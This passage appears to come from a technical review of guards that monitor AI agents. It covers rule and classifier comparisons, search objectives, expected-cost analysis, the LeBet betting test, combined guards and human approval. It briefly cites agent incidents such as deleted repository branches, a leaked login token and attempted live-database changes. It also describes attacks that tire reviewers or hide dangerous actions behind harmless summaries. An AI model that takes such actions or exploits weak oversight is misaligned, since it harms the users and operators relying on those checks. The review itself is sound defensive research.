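Even speeds cannot be compared across studies. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per check in Safety Sentry's tests and 0.83 seconds in AdaGuard's, but the two sets of tests used different hardware and inputs.

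### Comparisons on the same cases

The table includes only comparisons in which the guards judged the same cases and the results at least roughly separate misses from false alarms. It omits AutoSpec's own scores, which probably come from traces it had learned from, but includes the expert rules and the classifier that Ma and colleagues tested alongside it. It also omits SCOPE and BARRED because their accuracy figures do not separate the two errors.

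| Cases | Guards compared | Fewest misses | Fewest false alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code traces (Ma and colleagues) | Expert rules, prompted classifier | Expert rules: 1 of 38, against 12 | Classifier: 0, against 31 | Classifier had only ten labelled examples |
| Robot traces (Ma and colleagues) | Expert rules, prompted classifier | Classifier: 4 of 52, against 35 | Expert rules: 0 of 48, against 9 | Classifier had only ten labelled examples |
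| Hospital requests, GPT-4 (Xiang and colleagues) | GuardAgent, prompted judge | Judge: 0 of 162, against 4 | GuardAgent: 0 of 154, against 8 | Differences of a few cases |
| Web tasks, GPT-4 (Xiang and colleagues) | GuardAgent, prompted judge | GuardAgent: 20 of 100, against 35 | Tie at 0 | People wrote functions for GuardAgent |
| Web traces (Chen and colleagues) | ShieldAgent, GuardAgent, two prompted judges | ShieldAgent: about 13%, against 20% for the next best | ShieldAgent: 4.8%, against 7.1% for the next best | Only ShieldAgent had trained parts |
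| Malicious skills (Yang and colleagues) | SkillSonar, AgentSpec, TS-Guard | SkillSonar, judged by attack success | SkillSonar, judged by utility on harmless tasks | SkillSonar had learned from similar attacks |
| Office actions (Chen and colleagues) | Safety Sentry, prompted models | Safety Sentry: 5.0% under-asks | DeepSeek-V3: 3.7% over-asks, against 5.1% | Only Safety Sentry had trained on these labels |

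Hand-written rules did best at catching dangerous code and at avoiding false alarms on robots, while the prompted classifier was stronger at avoiding false alarms on code and at catching dangerous robot actions. Neither kind is therefore inherently stricter, because strictness depends on the particular rules or prompt. Generated checking code helped most where a decision required exact comparison with a list of permissions or user details. Trained guards did best on office actions, where the right decision often depended on the user's preferences. SkillSonar has the strongest result for a synthesised guard, but it is a set of written instructions, not a rule program.

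None of these studies uses the same labelled traces to search for rules and to train a classifier, and then tests both on new traces. Whether rules found by search make fewer errors than a classifier trained on the same data is still untested.

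## How the search objective decides which errors remain

A search returns the guard that its score ranks highest, so the choice of score settles how that guard's errors divide between misses and false alarms. Suppose a search produces three candidates and tests each on 100 unsafe and 100 safe actions:

| Candidate | Misses | False alarms | F1 | Safety-first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 0.899 | 1.060 |
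| B | 8 | 5 | **0.934** | 1.015 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.900 |

The safety-first score is (1 − miss rate) + 0.1 × (1 − false-alarm rate), a simplified version of the score used in SkillSonar. A ranks highest on this score, B on F1, which is AutoSpec's main criterion, and C on precision alone. If the score counted only misses, A would still rank highest in this list, but a guard that blocks everything would rank higher still.

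The score also affects which guards are available for the final choice, because a search mostly refines the guards that score highest. If F1 ranks A below B, the search may never generate the stricter guards that refining A would have produced.

### The cost of errors in use

A developer who can put a price on each kind of error can compare the candidates by expected cost. If π is the share of actions that are unsafe, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, and *c*ₘ and *c*𝒻 the costs of one miss and one false alarm, then

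expected cost per action = π*m* *c*ₘ + (1 − π)*f* *c*𝒻

Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are unsafe. If the candidates keep their error rates from the test, A makes 2 misses and 19,980 false alarms, B makes 8 misses and 4,995 false alarms, and C makes 20 misses and no false alarms. The next table gives each candidate's weighted error total, with each false alarm counted as 1. For example, if a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, B's total is 8 × 1,000 + 4,995 = 12,995.

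| Cost of a miss | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 20,180 | 5,795 | 2,000 | C |
| 1,000 false alarms | 21,980 | 12,995 | 20,000 | B |
| 10,000 false alarms | 39,980 | 84,995 | 200,000 | A |

The guard with the lowest total loss changes from C to B when a miss counts as much as about 416 false alarms, and from B to A at about 2,500. The first figure is uncertain because C was tested on only 100 safe actions. It raised no false alarms on them, but its true rate could be as high as 3%, or about 2,950 false alarms in use. B would then have a lower loss than C once a miss counted as much as only about 170 false alarms.

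Any score that combines the two error rates implies how many false alarms count as much as one miss, even if nobody chose that number. The safety-first score treats one percentage point of misses as equal to ten points of false alarms, so in 100,000 actions, one miss counts as much as 9,990 false alarms. The number is not fixed for F1, but near candidate B on the balanced test, one extra miss lowers F1 as much as 1.14 extra false alarms. Because safe actions are 999 times as common as unsafe ones in use, one miss there counts as much as about 1,140 false alarms.

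If the test had the same mixture as real use, F1 would be 0.010 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.889 for C. The search would then pick C, even though the guards and the scoring metric were the same.

The formula also counts all misses equally. Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents includes deleted branches in a remote code repository, an engineer's login token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a live database. The branches may be recoverable from another copy, while damage to a live database could stop a whole service. Developers can weight each unsafe test case by the harm it could cause and add up the weights of the cases that a guard misses. A guard with more misses may then score better than one with fewer, because its misses are less harmful.

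### Setting a limit or keeping several candidates

The harm from a miss is often unknown, so the search can instead minimise misses under a fixed limit on the false alarm rate. With a limit of 20%, the search selects A, with 5% it selects B, and with 1% it selects C. Percentages can make such a limit look stricter than it is, since a 5% rate still means 4,995 false alarms in the example. Even a 0.1% limit would allow about 100, and to show with 95% confidence that a guard's rate is below 0.1%, testers would need at least 2,995 safe cases with no false alarms. If B's 5% rate was measured on only 100 safe cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so B may well exceed the 5% limit.

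*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) instead minimises security risk subject to a required level of utility. It searches over harnesses, where a harness is the code that supplies a fixed model's context, runs its tools and checks its actions. The utility requirement excludes harnesses that seem safe only because they disable useful behaviour. The search can edit the harness but not the tests, the evaluator or the recorded results, so it cannot improve its score by making the tests easier.

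The other alternative is to keep every candidate that no other beats, a set called the Pareto frontier. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both kinds of error and better on at least one. A, B and C are all on the frontier, but a fourth candidate with 10 misses and 7 false alarms would not be, because B is better on both. The operator can choose from the frontier later, when it is clearer how much harm each kind of error does.

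A limit can select a guard that minimizing expected cost never would. A hypothetical candidate E, with 15 misses and 4 false alarms, would be the best choice under a limit of 4%, and no other candidate beats it on both kinds of error. But E never has the lowest expected cost, because its expected cost is lower than B's only if a miss counts as fewer than 143 false alarms, and lower than C's only if a miss counts as more than 799.

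The frontier also depends on which measures go into the comparison. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five sets of rules, P0 to P4, in order of increasing strictness, with 45 runs each:

| Rules | Violations prevented | Tasks completed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, P1 and P2 | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| P3 | 59.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| P4 | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

P4 beats P3 if only violations and blocked safe actions count. Both stay on the frontier when task completion is included, because P3 completed six runs and P4 completed three, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The drop from P2 to P3 is larger, from 16 completed runs to 6, but the rate of blocked safe actions barely reflects it.

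### Why the winner looks better than it is

All of these methods compare measured error rates. The winner's measured rate is usually lower than its true rate, because a search over hundreds of candidates tends to return one that was lucky on its test cases. This bias is smaller when the candidates' true error rates differ widely, because the ranking then depends less on luck.

Held-out data correct the estimate only if the researchers choose the final guard before using the data. If they test the best ten candidates on the held-out cases and report the winner's score, they reintroduce the same bias, though they are now choosing among ten candidates instead of hundreds.

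A statistical correction can partly replace fresh data. If a single guard chosen in advance misses nothing in 100 cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 3%. If the guard is instead the best of 300, the permitted 5% chance of error has to be divided by 300, and the same result only shows a miss rate below 8.3%. This correction works only if the researchers listed all 300 guards before the test. If the search writes new candidates in response to errors, the correction has to cover every guard the search could have written.

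### Learn then Bet

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make a guarantee on new runs the goal of the search. Their system, LeBet, learns readable rules for deciding when to stop or assist an agent. In their experiment, it stops coding runs that are likely to fail, so a false alarm is a stopped run that would have succeeded, and a miss is a failing run that continues. The experiment does not directly test dangerous actions, although the method could use any label that people can assign to a finished run.

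LeBet's rules have the same form as AutoSpec's, but LeBet does not stop the agent when a rule fires once. Successful agents also repeat actions and hit errors, so LeBet accumulates evidence over many steps.

The statistical test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that a rule will fire. The odds are fair if rules fire on a reference share *p* of steps. With *X*ₛ equal to 1 if any rule fires at step *s* and 0 otherwise, the gambler's money after step *t* is

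*E*ₜ = ∏ₛ₌₁ᵗ exp(λ*X*ₛ) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(λ))

where λ sets the size of the bets. LeBet intervenes when *E*ₜ reaches 1/α. In the experiment, *p* was 0.78, λ was about 0.328 and α was 0.01, so the gambler had to turn one unit into 100. Each firing raises the total by 6.5%, and each step without one cuts it by 23%, which cancels about four firings. If a rule fires at every step, the total passes 100 at step 73. LeBet could not intervene before step 50 in any case.

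If the chance of a firing never exceeds *p*, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The rules therefore have to fire less often than *p* in successful runs and more often in failing ones. LeBet searches for rules with the widest gap between the two groups. It records the highest share of firings that each successful run reaches after step 50, and the lowest share in each failing run.

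The developers decide which errors to tolerate by setting how many exceptions the search allows in each group. They let 10% of successful runs exceed the upper level for successes, but 60% of failing runs fall below the lower level for failures. The best rules found had levels of 0.68 and 0.88, and *p* is the midpoint. An objective that allows so many exceptions among failing runs is likely to produce a guard that misses most of them.

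LeBet searches over 5,356 predicates. Chen and colleagues built them by having a language model propose patterns and then varying the thresholds. The search adds or removes one rule or predicate at a time. Unlike AutoSpec, it sometimes accepts a worse set of rules, which helps it escape dead ends. After 20 searches of 10,000 rounds each, the best set had seven rules. One fires after at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Another fires if the agent had still made fewer than three edits eight steps earlier.

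#### What LeBet guarantees

Given the rules already learned, the guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm on the next run. At a confidence level the user chooses, that probability is at most the sum of two terms, one for errors in learning and one, α, for the betting test. In the paper's example, the learning term is 2%, so the total is 3% with α = 0.01 and 7% with α = 0.05. Lowering α tightens this bound but loosens a similar bound on misses.

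Two assumptions support these bounds:

- **Exchangeability.** Past and future runs with the same label must be interchangeable, so that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. They do not have to be independent. A new model, a new kind of task or an attacker who adapts to the rules would break this assumption.
- **Stability.** Exchanging training runs for similar ones must not greatly change how often the learned rules are expected to fire, except in a few runs.

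Stability lets LeBet learn its rules and set its threshold on the same data. A search that fits the peculiarities of a few runs will produce different rules when those runs change, which weakens the bound. A proof checker has verified the mathematics, but it cannot verify that real agents meet the assumptions.

The guarantee is also loose for small data sets. LeBet learned from 34 successful runs. Even with perfect stability and an unlimited supply of interchangeable runs, the paper's general formula gives a learning term of about 36% at 95% confidence. Setting α to 0.01 therefore does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%.

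#### Results on coding tasks

Chen and colleagues ran a small coding agent, based on the model Ministral 3 8B, on the 300 tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. LeBet learned its rules from 180 of these runs, and the rules stayed fixed for the other 120.

| Runs | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 46 of 146 (31.5%) | 38.8% |
| New | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 29 of 98 (29.6%) | 34.5% |

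On new runs, the false-alarm rate was almost five times as high as on the runs that guided the search. Selection bias produces this pattern, but with so few successes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The 95% interval for the new false-alarm rate is 5% to 33%.

LeBet's objective made it likely to miss failing runs, and it missed 70% of them. Whether it is useful depends on how the user weighs solved tasks against tokens. With LeBet, the agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22 but used about a third fewer tokens, or 24% fewer per solved task. A user who needs as many solved tasks as possible would be better off without it. The published results compare LeBet only with no early stopping, so a simple step limit might have saved as many tokens.

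Two of the published runs had identical evidence at every step until LeBet stopped them at step 73. In one, which would have failed, the agent kept retrying an edit to text that was not in the file. In the other, which would have succeeded, the agent had already changed a program's default file permissions and was checking the documentation.

### Combining two guards

A developer can also change the balance of errors by combining existing guards, without running a new search. Suppose a second guard has the same error rates as B, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks an action when either guard flags it, an unsafe action gets through only if both miss it, so the miss rate falls to 0.08² = 0.64%. A safe action gets through only if both allow it, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the system blocks an action only when both guards flag it, misses rise and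 false alarms fall.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if a miss = 100 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 | Cost if a miss = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 8% | 5% | 5,795 | 12,995 | 84,995 |
| Block if either objects | 0.64% | 9.75% | 9,804 | 10,380 | 16,140 |
| Block only if both object | 15.36% | 0.25% | 1,786 | 15,610 | 153,850 |

For each weighting of misses against false alarms, one of the combinations has a lower weighted error than A, B and C. But this assumes that the two guards err independently, which is optimistic. If both miss the same dangers, blocking an action when either guard flags it leaves the miss rate at 8% and may still double the false alarms. Two prompts for the same model are more likely to miss the same dangers than a model and a rule program are.

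Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, which lowers false alarms but increases misses. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's figures, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data. If one action in a thousand is unsafe, and the miss rates match those from Anthropic's 52 real incidents, using both stages is better than using the first alone unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. The design also saves computation, because the slower second stage runs only on actions the first has flagged. If either stage could block an action on its own, the second would have to run on everything the first allowed.

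### Referring doubtful actions to a person

A guard can also request a person's approval instead of blocking an action. If the person approves a safe action, the false alarm delays the agent by a few seconds instead of making it abandon the step. But stopping the dangerous actions that the guard catches then depends on the person's attention.

Let *q* be the chance that a particular action is unsafe, *R* the cost of a miss in false alarms, *a* the cost of asking, and *h* the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop. If reviewers never reject a safe action, the expected costs are:

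| Decision | Expected cost | With *q* = 1%, *R* = 1,000 and *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | *qR* | 10 |
| Block | 1 − *q* | 0.99 |
| Ask | *a* + *q*(1 − *h*)*R* | 0.6 if *h* = 95%, 8.7 if *h* = 13.6% |

In this example, asking is better than blocking only if reviewers stop at least 91% of dangerous actions. The testers that Anthropic's vendor hired stopped 13.6%.

These costs apply to each question separately, but every question makes the reviewer less attentive to the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It argues that safety is highest when a guard refers only some actions to the reviewer, so a guard that refers more actions can be less safe.

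The three-candidate example shows how this can happen. In 100,000 actions, B flags 92 unsafe actions and 4,995 safe ones. If it refers them all to reviewers, who spend ten seconds on each, the review takes 14 hours. C refers only 80 actions, all unsafe, and their review takes 13 minutes. Anthropic's testers stopped 17% of dangerous actions early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. If C's reviewers match the early rate and B's match the later one, C's reviewers stop about 14 dangerous actions and B's stop about 5, although B detected more of them.

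People may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. Reviewing a plan also cannot catch a dangerous step that the agent decides on later.

Several companies use different kinds of referral for different risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person who changes its details before it runs. Changing the details takes more effort than clicking "approve",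 so this is practical only for a small number of actions.

The same document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of dangerous actions. An attacker who can make an agent trigger 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one will face a tired reviewer, so a catch rate measured at the start of a session would be too high.
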